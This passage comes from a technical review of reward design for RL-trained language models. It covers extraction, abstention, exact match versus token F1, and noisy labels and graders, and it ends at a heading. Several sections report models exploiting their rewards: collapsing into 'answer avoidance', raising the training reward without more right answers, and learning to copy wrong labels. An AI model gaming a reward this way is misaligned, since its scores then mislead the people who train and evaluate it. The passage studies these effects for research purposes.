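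Boundaries did not become noticeably tighter either. The researchers attribute the benefit of the span reward to more precise boundaries. But on PHEE, the dataset about drug side effects, adding this reward raised the F1 for finding arguments by 4.67 points and the F1 that also requires the right role by 14.15. Most of the second gain must have come from better roles, which the span reward does not target directly.

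### Different ways to combine F1 scores

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models on event extraction with F1 as the reward in *EventRL*. They first fine-tuned each model on labelled examples. During reinforcement learning, they compared a randomly sampled record with the one the model produces when it always picks the most probable token. The advantage is the difference between the two rewards, so it isn't computed over a group of samples.

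They tried three rewards: the F1 score for arguments, the average of the F1 scores for triggers and arguments, and the product of those two scores. A record with every trigger right and every argument wrong scores 0.5 under the average but 0 under the other two. The table shows results averaged over four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Training covered seven event types, and the second test used 19 others.

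| Training | Familiar event types | New event types |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.4 | 45.2 |
| Then argument F1 | 62.8 | 46.2 |
| Then average F1 | 62.0 | 46.8 |
| Then product of F1 scores | 62.8 | 46.9 |

All three rewards did better than fine-tuning, and they differed from each other by less than a point. No reward was best for every model. For LLaMa-7B, the smallest general-purpose model, the number of events whose type was not in the instructions fell from 133 to 99, 87 and 78 with the three rewards, in the order of the table. The number of events with the wrong structure, such as a role that the event type does not allow, fell from 51 to 50, 35 and 43. All three rewards give partial credit, so these results don't show how a binary reward would have done.

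These gains also depended on training directly on the gold records. When the model's most probable record scored below a threshold, Gao and colleagues trained it to copy the gold record instead. Without this step, partial credit alone made LLaMa-7B worse. Its argument F1 fell from 40.74 after fine-tuning to 27.25 with the argument F1 reward and 36.01 with the product reward.

*EAGER* compares its own method with a new implementation of EventRL, but reports two conflicting sets of results. In the main comparison, EventRL averages 23.54 and EAGER 30.79. In the appendix, the dataset scores average 27.40 for EventRL and 30.04 for EAGER. EAGER's lead over the best earlier method is either 5.15 points or 2.64, depending on which tables are right.

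### Ten parts accuracy to one part form

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, trained models to find names in text and label each one as, for example, a person, a place or a band. The model explains its reasoning before it lists the names. Its reward is

$$R = 10\,F_1 + R_{\text{schema}}$$

The schema term is 1 if the list has the right structure and uses only permitted labels, and 0 otherwise. A faulty list with an F1 of 0.8 scores 8, the same as a valid list with an F1 of 0.7. The reward therefore gives F1 priority over schema validity, the reverse of Hu and Wu's recipe reward. As in Dr. GRPO, the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, so the weight of 10 keeps its effect even in groups that differ only in F1.

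Reinforcement learning raised the average F1 on seven test sets from 63.0 to 65.1 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 70.2 to 72.4 for one with 8 billion. Two of the test sets, on films and restaurants, come from collections that also supplied examples for the reinforcement learning, which might have inflated the gain. But the larger model's scores on these two sets hardly changed, and its average score on the five unfamiliar subjects rose by about 3 points.

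Better labels made a much larger difference. Huang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, relabel an existing collection and then filtered the results. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the new labels gave an F1 of 60.6, compared with 40.3 on the old ones. Their ablation compares stages of training rather than different rewards, so their choice of a ten-to-one ratio remains untested.

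### Pricing a wrong answer against "I don't know"

In the EAGER experiments, changing the reward moved the model between writing too much and writing too little, but nobody set an explicit penalty for either error. Researchers have set such penalties in question answering, where a model can decline to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards under GRPO. The binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward differs only in giving 0 for "I don't know".

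They trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents, the setting closest to extraction.

| Training | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: no answer | All four: right | All four: wrong | All four: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
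| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With binary reward, the model almost stopped saying "I don't know". The three-level reward halved the share of wrong answers on CRAG and lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. Across all four collections, wrong answers fell by 28.9 points and right answers by 7.8. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 50.1 to 14.6 per cent and right answers from 47.9 to 37.6 per cent.

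The way GRPO compares rollouts explains both results. Under binary reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so its advantage is negative when another rollout is right and zero otherwise. Under the three-level reward, it scores 0, which is above the group's average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. If one rollout is right, one abstains and two are wrong, the average is −0.25 and abstaining has an advantage of +0.30. If two are right, one abstains and one is wrong, the average is +0.25 and the advantage of abstaining is −0.30. Training therefore favours abstaining on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, which is also when abstaining maximises expected credit under these scores.

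Wei and colleagues then changed the reward for abstaining and kept the others at +1 and −1. On CRAG, this gave:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As expected, the model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining rose. Raising that reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. If the second change only turned answers into abstentions, about 63 per cent of the lost answers were right, which fits a threshold that moves from 50 to 75 per cent. On the same assumption, only 13 per cent of the answers lost in the first change were right, below the expected 25 to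 50 per cent. The model had therefore probably been answering some questions on which its accuracy was below the 25 per cent needed to make answering worthwhile.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance. They measure balance as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which weights answers the same way as that reward. If a wrong answer counted twice as much as a right one, the +0.5 reward would score slightly higher, with 18.9 points to 17.8.

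A penalty for wrong answers also makes the scorer's errors more harmful. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge used in the runs above with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined to answer almost everything. Its error rate was only 3.6 per cent, but the published scores imply that it gave almost no right answers. This probably happened because the rules rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. If a checker accepts fewer than half of a model's answers, declining earns more reward than answering, even for a model that is usually right. An extraction reward that compares strings strictly and penalises mismatches could similarly teach a model to leave fields blank when it knows the value but not the preferred spelling. Canonicalisation would reduce this risk without giving credit for a different name.

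Later methods adjust the reward to the model's confidence or knowledge. *KARL* (2026), which trains models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, describes an earlier reward that penalises confident errors in particular. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler version. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, gave +1 for "I don't know" on that question. This improved results with the binary reward, but with the three-level reward the average balance fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the labels for which questions the model couldn't answer went out of date as it learned. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies abstention training to agents that search for evidence and may end with "not enough information".

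### From unanswered questions to blank fields

Unlike an unanswered question, a blank field can be correct. The benchmark *ExtractBench* distinguishes fields that the model explicitly marks as empty from fields that it leaves out of the record. It also counts omissions, where the gold record has a value and the model's record lacks the field, separately from hallucinations, where the gold field is empty and the model supplies a value.

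A reward could follow the same division. For fields that have a value in the gold, it could give +1 for the right value, 0 for a blank and −1 for a wrong value, as in the TruthRL experiments. For fields that are empty in the gold, it could give a small credit for a blank and a penalty for an invented value, as in the receipt reward of Wang and colleagues. If each correct blank earned a full point instead, an empty record would score 0.63 on a receipt with 12 of its 19 fields empty in the gold.

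The training signal is also weaker than in question answering, where "I don't know" is the whole answer and its advantage reflects that one decision. In a record with five fields, leaving a doubtful field blank instead of getting it wrong raises the record's average score by 0.2, and a mistake in any other field can offset this gain. Comparing rollouts field by field, as Zu and colleagues do for page elements, would make the decision easier to learn.

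None of the extraction experiments discussed here trains several models, each with different penalties for blanks and wrong values. EAGER's ablation is the closest, because its rewards changed the numbers of extra and missing arguments, though indirectly.

### The missing test on misspelled names

The same gap exists for near-miss credit. None of the experiments discussed here trains one extractor with string similarity and another with exact match, then counts the misspelled names in their output. Godoy evaluated Extract-0 with its own training reward, which can hide such errors. Clay and colleagues compared edit distance with exact match, but only on one memorised sentence. The evidence that edit similarity teaches an extractor to write wrong names is therefore still theoretical.

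A direct test would train copies of one model on the same documents, each with a different reward for name fields: exact match after canonicalisation, edit similarity, or edit similarity plus a substantial bonus for an exact match. Everything else would stay the same, including the scores for other fields, the number of rollouts and the length of training. Each reward would need several random seeds. Repeating the test with a weaker starting model would also be useful, since near-miss credit may help most when exact matches are rare.

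The documents should include both clear and damaged names. On clear names, edit similarity and exact match give the highest reward to the same answer, so a difference between models trained with the two rewards would show that the smaller penalty for a near miss makes the model careless. On damaged names, theory predicts that edit similarity will make the model more likely to write a name that is close to all the plausible readings. Experimenters can test this by blurring a name so that it could be Karin, Maron or Marit, then checking whether the model writes "Marin", which is one letter away from each, more often.

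A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because it treats every wrong name alike. The experimenters would have to sort the answers into at least five groups:

| Answer | Example | What an increase would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted variant | Paktya for Paktia | the alias table matters more than the reward |
| Misspelling of the right name | Kandhar for Kandahar | the model has become careless about copying |
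| Another real name | Paktika for Paktia | the reward makes confusing names too cheap |
| Blend of possible names | Marin for Karin, Maron or Marit | the model has learned to hedge |
| Blank | nothing for Paktia | the model has become more cautious |

When the text is clear, a program could find many of the misspellings by checking whether each name appears in the document, as EAGER's grounding reward does. People would have to check the rest, particularly when the gold record might be wrong.

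The test set would have to be fairly large, because modern models rarely misspell a name they can read. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misspellings from 2 to 3 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experimenters would need about 3,800 names for each reward. This estimate assumes the names are independent and ignores differences between training runs. Testing every model on the same names could reduce the number needed.

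The same study could also test blank fields by training each version with and without a penalty for wrong names. Theory predicts that the model trained with edit similarity would leave fewer damaged names blank and write more wrong names.

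## Experiments with short answers and other checkable outputs

Question answering is the closest substitute for such a test. Many factual questions have a name, date or number as their answer, which a scorer can compare with the gold answer just as it would compare one extracted field. The reward depends on this one value, so these experiments test near-miss credit more directly than experiments with tool calls do.

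These tasks differ from extraction in how the model gets its answer. An extractor is given the document, but most of the models below have to search for the answer, often in several steps, and can hit a length limit before they reach one. A reward can therefore raise accuracy by improving the searches, or by getting the model to finish, without making it any better at copying a name.

### What counts as a near miss

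The search experiments give credit for near misses through token F1, which compares whole words. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* compared token F1 with a judging model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and listed examples where they disagreed. Here are four of them, with edit similarity (ignoring capitals) added for comparison.

| Gold answer | Model's answer | Judged right? | Token F1 | Edit similarity |
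|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | no | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| akele | Akela | yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | yes | 0 | 0.93 |

Token F1 and edit similarity both give substantial credit for the wrong illustrator and the wrong birthday. But token F1 gives no credit for Paktika when the correct answer is Paktia. Experiments with token F1 can therefore show whether it helps to give credit for a partly right name or date, but not whether edit similarity teaches a model to confuse the two names.

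### Three rewards for a small search agent

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO with five attempts per question. The training questions came from MuSiQue, where each answer depends on two to four linked facts, so the model often needs information from one page to choose its next search. They tested the model on 51,713 questions from seven collections, of which only MuSiQue was used in training.

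They compared three rewards: exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 instead of 0 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the gold. (The floor has an odd side effect. If the gold answer is one word and the model buries it in a 40-word answer, F1 is 0.05, so the model would have earned more by leaving the right word out.)

Each reward had three training runs with different random seeds. Some runs were longer than others, so the fairest comparison uses the best saved version of each model from the first 180 training steps. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers, averaged over the seven collections.

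| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Token F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Token F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Every training run improved on the untrained model, which scored 9.2 per cent. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the test also used exact match. It also came last on average token F1 and on a lenient check that accepts any answer containing the gold one. The two F1 rewards scored too close together to rank.

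If the reward made no difference, the probability that a reward chosen in advance would come last with all three seeds is 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues designed the experiment to test the exact-match reward, but they did not register a prediction that it would lose. The probability that some reward among the three would come last every time is 0.11, which makes the result weaker evidence.

They suspect that the exact-match reward gave every attempt in too many groups the same reward. Early in training, fewer than 5 per cent of attempts were exactly right. If that rate were the same for every question, about 79 per cent of groups of five would contain no right answer. They did not record how often this happened, but with every seed the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients, which determine the size of the updates. They acknowledge that larger groups might work just as well as a finer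 reward. With 16 attempts per question, the share of groups without a right answer would fall to about 47 per cent.

### Finishing and answering

The exact-match model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish. On the four collections of multi-step questions, 22.8 per cent of its attempts ran out of turns or ended without a readable answer, compared with 12.7 per cent with token F1 and 5.0 per cent with the floor.

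When the exact-match model finished an attempt, it was at least as accurate as the other two. Among finished attempts, all three models did best when they had searched twice. With two searches, the exact-match model was right 38.6 per cent of the time, the token-F1 model 37.8 per cent and the floored model 34.1 per cent. This comparison may favour the exact-match model, because the attempts it failed to finish could have been on harder questions.

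A rough calculation suggests that unfinished attempts could account for the whole deficit. If finished answers were equally accurate under exact match and token F1, the difference in unfinished attempts would lower the exact-match score by about 12 per cent in relative terms. The actual gap was 11 per cent, although that figure also includes the single-step questions.

The likely reason is the length limit. Before training, 72 to 75 per cent of attempts ended without a valid answer, nearly always because they had reached the limit. An exact-match reward gives zero to these attempts and to finished wrong answers, so finishing raises the reward only when the answer is exactly right. Token F1 gives partial credit to many wrong answers, so finishing can raise the reward even when the answer is wrong. By the end of training, only about 1 per cent of attempts hit the limit under either F1 reward,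 compared with 9.7, 14.1 and 35.6 per cent in the three exact-match runs.

The scores for separate collections fit this explanation. Using the best version from each full run, exact match and token F1 both averaged 38.7 per cent on the three single-step question collections. On the four multi-step collections, token F1 averaged 26.6 per cent and exact match 22.4 per cent. Exact match was 1.2 points ahead on PopQA, a single-step collection that is probably the closest of the seven to filling in a name field, since its answers are short names.

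For extraction, the study therefore supports near-miss credit less than its averages suggest. A model filling in five fields from a supplied document rarely reaches the length limit, and credit for valid form could reward finishing without rewarding a wrong name. Jayadas and colleagues did not test an exact-match reward with the 0.1 floor, which would have separated the effects of the two kinds of credit.

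### A higher reward without more right answers

The same experiment illustrates why a rising training reward can mislead. The table shows the highest values reached during training with seed 44.

| Reward | Highest average reward | Highest share of exactly right training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| Token F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Token F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The floored reward rose highest, but the model trained on it had the lowest peak share of right answers of the three. At the start of training, all three models were right 4.5 to 4.8 per cent of the time, yet the floored reward averaged 0.113 and the exact-match reward 0.045. Jayadas and colleagues warn against comparing training rewards for this reason, and rank the models only on the separate test.

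They also list several limits. They trained one small model on one collection, and 180 steps is little more than half of one pass through the data. The exact-match reward may simply be slow to start. In the longest run, its score rose from 24.9 per cent in the first 180 steps to 31.8 by step 310. That passed the floored reward's 30.9, but token F1 had reached 35.2 by then.

The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its score on the test questions, which inflates every result. They say that only the 6.9-point gap between token F1 and exact match with seed 44 is clearly larger than this effect. That gap had halved by the end of the run.

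### A model that stopped answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that token F1 did worse than exact match as a reward. They trained two larger models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used PPO, an older method related to GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. The percentages of exactly right answers are again averages over seven collections.

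| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 17.2 |
| Token F1 | 28.8 | 39.1 |
| Exact match | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 32.1 | 42.9 |

Training with token F1 as the reward produced lower scores than training with exact match, even when token F1 was also the test measure (47.1 versus 49.6 for the larger model). The model's score fell sharply during token F1 training because it gave fewer answers, though the answers it did give stayed about as accurate. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They stopped it by subtracting 0.1 from the reward when an attempt contained no answer and another 0.1 when it contained no search. With these penalties, training with token F1 worked slightly better than training with exact match.

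They attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both earning zero, which means the model can settle into not answering. But exact match gives zero to every wrong answer, while token F1 gives some of them credit, which should make answering more attractive. The explanation therefore applies even more to exact match and doesn't account for the difference in results between the two rewards.

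The final comparison doesn't isolate partial credit either, because Xu and colleagues never added the penalties to the exact-match reward. Penalised token F1 led by 0.7 points in the larger model, but that lead could come entirely from the penalties. It could also be due to chance, since they report only one score per setting.

Jayadas and colleagues saw no such avoidance in their token-F1 runs, although one run lost much of its test accuracy between steps 130 and 190 before recovering. They also cite R1-Searcher, an earlier agent with 7 billion parameters, for which token F1 beat exact match in a single-seed comparison. They consider the trigger for the collapse an open question.

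In extraction, the equivalent failure would be a model that leaves more and more fields blank. A developer can catch this during training by tracking the share of fields the model fills in separately from its accuracy on those fields.

### A more tolerant pass-or-fail check

Exact match rejects right answers that are worded differently, a weakness that near-miss credit partly hides. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* describes a way to fix this without giving credit for wrong answers. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with the reward coming either from token F1 or from a cheap judging model that marks each answer right or wrong. Over three runs with each reward, the judging model's reward produced much better results.

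The test also used a judging model from the same family as the training judge, and this might have favoured the judged reward. However, a judge from another company worked about as well in training. The two judges from the same family agreed on 97.6 per cent of 1,176 answers, and when they disagreed, the cheap one was wrong about as often as the expensive one.

The judge accepts "Akela" for "akele" and rejects "Laurel" for "Lauren", so it probably does better than token F1 because it corrects both scores that are too low and scores that are too high. Canonicalisation makes the same corrections for fields with known variants. The experiment had no exact-match run, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from accepting different wording.

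The researchers also tried giving the model a small reward when it finished with an answer that the judge marked wrong, but this made almost no difference. Credit for finishing may matter only when the model often fails to finish.

### Binary reward for physics problems

Physics answers are also short and checkable, though they are usually numbers or formulas that the model has to work out. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,268 problems and recommends a binary reward. The reward is 1 if the final answer is within 1 per cent of the gold number, is an equivalent formula or is the right multiple-choice letter.

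The alternative, which Yang calls dense, adds 0.10 for putting the answer in a box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction in the working. It subtracts 0.25 if the answer violates a conservation law and caps the total at 1. The additions are for form, so a number close to the right one earns nothing extra.

One of Yang's examples makes this clear. The right answer is 19.6 newtons, and four of the eight attempts give it. The advantages below follow from the listed rewards. (Yang prints slightly different ones, which do not.)

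| Final answer | Form | Binary reward | Advantage | Dense reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four attempts) | varies | 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
| 42.0 | box, units and fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | box and fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8 | box and units | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| none | no box | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.59 |

The well-presented answer of 42.0 is more than twice the right value, but it gets a higher reward than 19.8, which is off by 1 per cent. Training would discourage 42.0 less than half as strongly as it would under the binary reward.

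Yang argues that extra points matter mainly when they change how attempts in a group compare, because training rescales the rewards in each group. The dense reward changed the order of 14.3 per cent of pairs within groups, and 87 per cent of these changes were between two wrong answers, so the extra points mostly taught the model which wrong answers were better presented. The differences they add also widen the spread of rewards, which shrinks the advantage of a right answer, though only slightly in the table.

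This argument assumes that the group contains a right answer. Yang had removed the problems that the model always or never solved, about 22 per cent of the total, so the binary reward could provide a signal. The argument doesn't cover groups in which every attempt fails, which is where designers usually want partial credit.

Yang compared the rewards by training one model with each, using the same seed and 60 training steps. The table shows the percentage of open-ended problems that a judging model marked correct.

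| Test | Untrained | Dense | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 19.2 | 25.6 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.7 | 37.0 |

The largest gap, on PhysReason, is one of the least reliable. Two further PhysReason runs with the binary reward scored 43.1 and 43.4 per cent, so runs with the same reward differed by 11 points, more than the 8.9-point gap between the rewards. When a second, more lenient judge marked the same answers, the dense reward led by 53.5 to 51.9 per cent. Yang thinks this judge accepted well-presented answers that were nearly right.

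The result is more reliable on PhysOlym-A, a set of olympiad problems that Yang assembled and checked for overlap with the training data. The other two binary runs scored 25.0 and 28.2 per cent, both well above the single dense run. Yang did not train a model with credit for nearly right numbers, so the study is evidence only against rewarding form once a model can already produce it.

### Sorting the results by starting accuracy

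In the tool-calling experiments, partial credit tended to help models that rarely succeeded. The table sorts this section's results by how often the model was right before training. It also includes Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment because it used edit distance. Yang's study comes last because its starting accuracy varies by test.

| Right before training | Study | Partial credit for | Better reward |
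|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48% | Clay and colleagues, original model | similar characters | partial credit, by about 40 points |
| 5.5% | Xu and colleagues, smaller model | shared words | exact match, by 0.9 |
| 9.2% | Jayadas and colleagues | shared words | partial credit, by 3.4 |
| 14% | Clay and colleagues, fine-tuned model | similar characters | exact match |
| 17.2% | Xu and colleagues, larger model | shared words | exact match, by 3.1 |
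| 8.0–39.3% | Yang | form | binary, on three of four tests |

Starting accuracy explains only part of the pattern. Xu and colleagues' smaller model started below Jayadas and colleagues' model, yet it did slightly better with exact match than with token F1. Within each study that had two starting points, though, partial credit worked better for the weaker model. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, using token F1 instead of exact match lowered the smaller model's score by 0.9 points and the larger model's by 3.1. With the penalties added, token F1 beat exact match by 2.4 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger. The models also differ in size, so starting accuracy may not be the cause.

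Starting accuracy also combines two abilities, finishing an answer and getting it right. At the start of training, the model of Jayadas and colleagues finished only about a quarter of its attempts, and roughly one in six of the finished answers was exactly right. An extractor that always returns a valid record could have the same low accuracy because it misreads the names. Credit for finishing would not help that extractor, and none of these experiments shows that credit for shared words would help it read better. Before choosing a reward, a developer can measure how often the untrained model gives an answer and how often the answers it gives are right.

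## Errors in reference answers and reports from running systems

The rewards discussed so far treat the gold record as correct. In Strick van Linschoten's data, 197 of the 4,822 records, or 4.1 per cent, spell a province "paktya". If a model writes the usual "paktia" on one of these records and gets everything else right, exact match gives this correct answer 0.8 instead of 1. He describes "paktya" as the outlier but doesn't say how many records concern the province, so the share of its labels with that spelling is unknown.

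### One score with several meanings

Strick van Linschoten includes such a record among his four samples, and his table correctly attributes the 0.8 to the model using the standard spelling when the label did not. Later in the post, he worries that the high score signals that "it's ok to misspell province names". The example doesn't support this, because the province earned nothing and the whole 0.8 came from the other four fields.

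His worry would apply to a record where the label was "paktia" and the model wrote "paktya" or "paktika". Those records also score 0.8, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the model misspelled the province, named the wrong one or gave a right answer that the label contradicts.

GRPO can train a model to reproduce a bad label. Suppose the label is "paktya", a variant of the standard "paktia", and four rollouts have every other field right. If one writes "paktya" and three write "paktia", the scores are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The variant gets an advantage of +1.73 and the standard spelling −0.58. On records labelled "paktia", the advantage favours the standard spelling, so a model that can't predict the labeller's spelling will tend towards the more common one. If all four rollouts write "paktia", their scores are equal and the label has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly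 under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls any wrong label active if the model can produce the wrong answer in its rollouts and inactive if it cannot.

### Three ways to deal with a bad label

*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* recommends handling spelling variants in the reward, because a builder can't always fix the data at its source. Here a builder could, since replacing one spelling in 197 records takes a single command. The table compares correcting the labels, accepting listed variants, and giving credit for edit similarity. The release names Paktia in every row, and the last two rows cover a hypothetical case in which the labeller wrote down the wrong province.

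| Model writes | Original label | Exact match, corrected label | Alias table, original label | Edit similarity, original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paktia | paktya | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| paktya | paktia | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| paktiya | paktia | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| paktika | paktia | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| paktia | paktika | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| paktika | paktika | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only correcting the labels fixes a label that names the wrong province. An alias table also accepts variants in the model's output, which corrected labels do not. Together, the two methods give the right score in every row except the one for "paktiya". Edit similarity reduces the credit that right answers lose, but it gives "paktika" as much credit as "paktiya".

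GRPO can remove even this softening, because its advantages don't depend on the size of the gap when all the other records tie. With edit similarity, the four rollouts above score 1, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97, and the one that copies the bad label still gets an advantage of +1.73. *Reward design* also suggests a slight penalty for a disliked spelling, which GRPO could magnify in the same way.

### How often labels are wrong

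Strick van Linschoten counted only one variant spelling, so the total error rate in his labels could be higher. Audits in related tasks have found far more errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with SQL queries. One researcher proposed each correction, another verified it, and a third settled disagreements. Nonesung and colleagues had people review the text box positions in the labels for their Thai training pages.

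| Labels | Number checked | Number faulty | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases, the spelling "paktya" only | 4,822 | 197 (4%) | all records |
| BIRD training queries | 600 | 372 (62%) | random sample |
| BIRD queries in a test set | 498 | 161 (32%) | whole set |
| Thai pages, box positions | 4,562 | 1,961 (43%) | pages with suspicious boxes |

The Thai figure overstates the error rate of the whole collection because reviewers concentrated on pages where the boxes left much of the text uncovered. In a separate check, a judging model accepted the layout labels of 3,941 of 7,933 pages on the first pass and another 3,138 after revision. The researchers discarded the remaining 854. None of these audits measures errors in labelled names or events. A query can be wrong in more ways than a province can, so 62 per cent is a poor estimate for a field in a press release.

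Zhu and Kang also found the opposite mistake, in which a dataset marks right answers as wrong. Earlier researchers had built a set of maths problems with deliberately incorrect labels, but at least 16.4 per cent of those labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one reference answer. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Similar faults occur in extraction, where a scorer may accept only one spelling of a name or one date format.

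### Training on wrong labels

Zhu and Kang trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the 600 BIRD questions, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. The reward was 1 if the model's query returned the same result as the gold query, 0 if it did not, and −1 if the output lacked the required tags. On a test set with corrected labels, the models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate.

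This is strong evidence that label quality matters, because the labels changed and the reward stayed the same. All five models lost accuracy, and the losses are larger than many of the differences between binary and graded rewards in the tool-calling experiments. But most of the labels in the sample were wrong, so a data set with a few variant spellings may do much less harm.

Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong labels in their maths experiments. A model with 7 billion parameters lost 1.5 per cent when a tenth of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 per cent when all of them were. Training only on wrong labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Some earlier studies had concluded that this kind of training tolerates bad labels, but Zhu and Kang attribute a prominent example to correct labels among the supposedly wrong ones.

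The problem did not show in the training reward, which was on average 149 per cent higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. The wrong labels came from an untrained copy of the same model, so the model could easily repeat these mistakes, and training rewarded it for doing so. In the terms above, the labels were active. The same could happen to an extractor whose gold records come from a language model. Larger models wrote most of the Thai labels for Typhoon OCR 2, the document reader that Nonesung and colleagues trained. If Typhoon OCR 2 tends to misread the same pages as those models, its reward will rise when it repeats their mistakes.

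Random labels did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 per cent below its untrained score. This is surprising, since a model rarely guesses a random number, and a group without a match gives no training signal. The rare matches may have caused the drop, because a single lucky answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87. Most of what the model learned may therefore have come from chance matches.

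*From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of wrong labels, reporting that GRPO is moderately robust to them. It attributes this to the fact that GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is wrong in the same way. That holds for inactive labels, but it gives no protection when some rollouts match the wrong label and others don't, as happened in the maths experiments.

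### Graders that make random mistakes

A grader can also be wrong when the label is right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe such a grader by two rates: how often it accepts a wrong answer and how often it rejects a right one. Call these ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. Under a binary reward, a right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

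$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that grading errors multiply the update in Dr. GRPO by 1 minus the sum of two rates, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. If those rates are 5 and 20 per cent, 75 per cent of the signal remains. The update keeps its direction as long as the two rates sum to less than 1. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change.

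The formula also lets us compare near-miss credit with grader error. Edit similarity gives "paktika" 0.86 when the answer is Paktia. In Dr. GRPO, if we ignore the limits on each update, this has the same average effect as a grader that accepts the wrong province 86 per cent of the time. Only 14 per cent of the reward difference between the right and wrong provinces remains. A builder who would reject a grader with that error rate should be equally reluctant to use edit similarity for province names.

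If the builder can estimate the two error rates, a correction can restore the lost signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code from such a correction. Cai and colleagues also report gains from theirs, in tests with both artificial and real grader errors. But when Zhu and Kang tried one of Cai and colleagues' corrections on the faulty BIRD labels, it didn't consistently improve on GRPO, and the models still performed 5.1 to 16.3 per cent worse than those trained on clean data. In their maths tests, the correction helped little even though they supplied the true error rate.

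Zhu and Kang point out that these methods assume random errors, whereas real label errors depend on the question. For example, exact match always rejects "paktia" on the 197 records labeled "paktya" and never rejects it on records with the standard spelling, so an average rejection rate describes neither group. Once a builder knows which records are affected, correcting their labels is easier than adjusting the training method.

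### Sidekick and the catch-all tag

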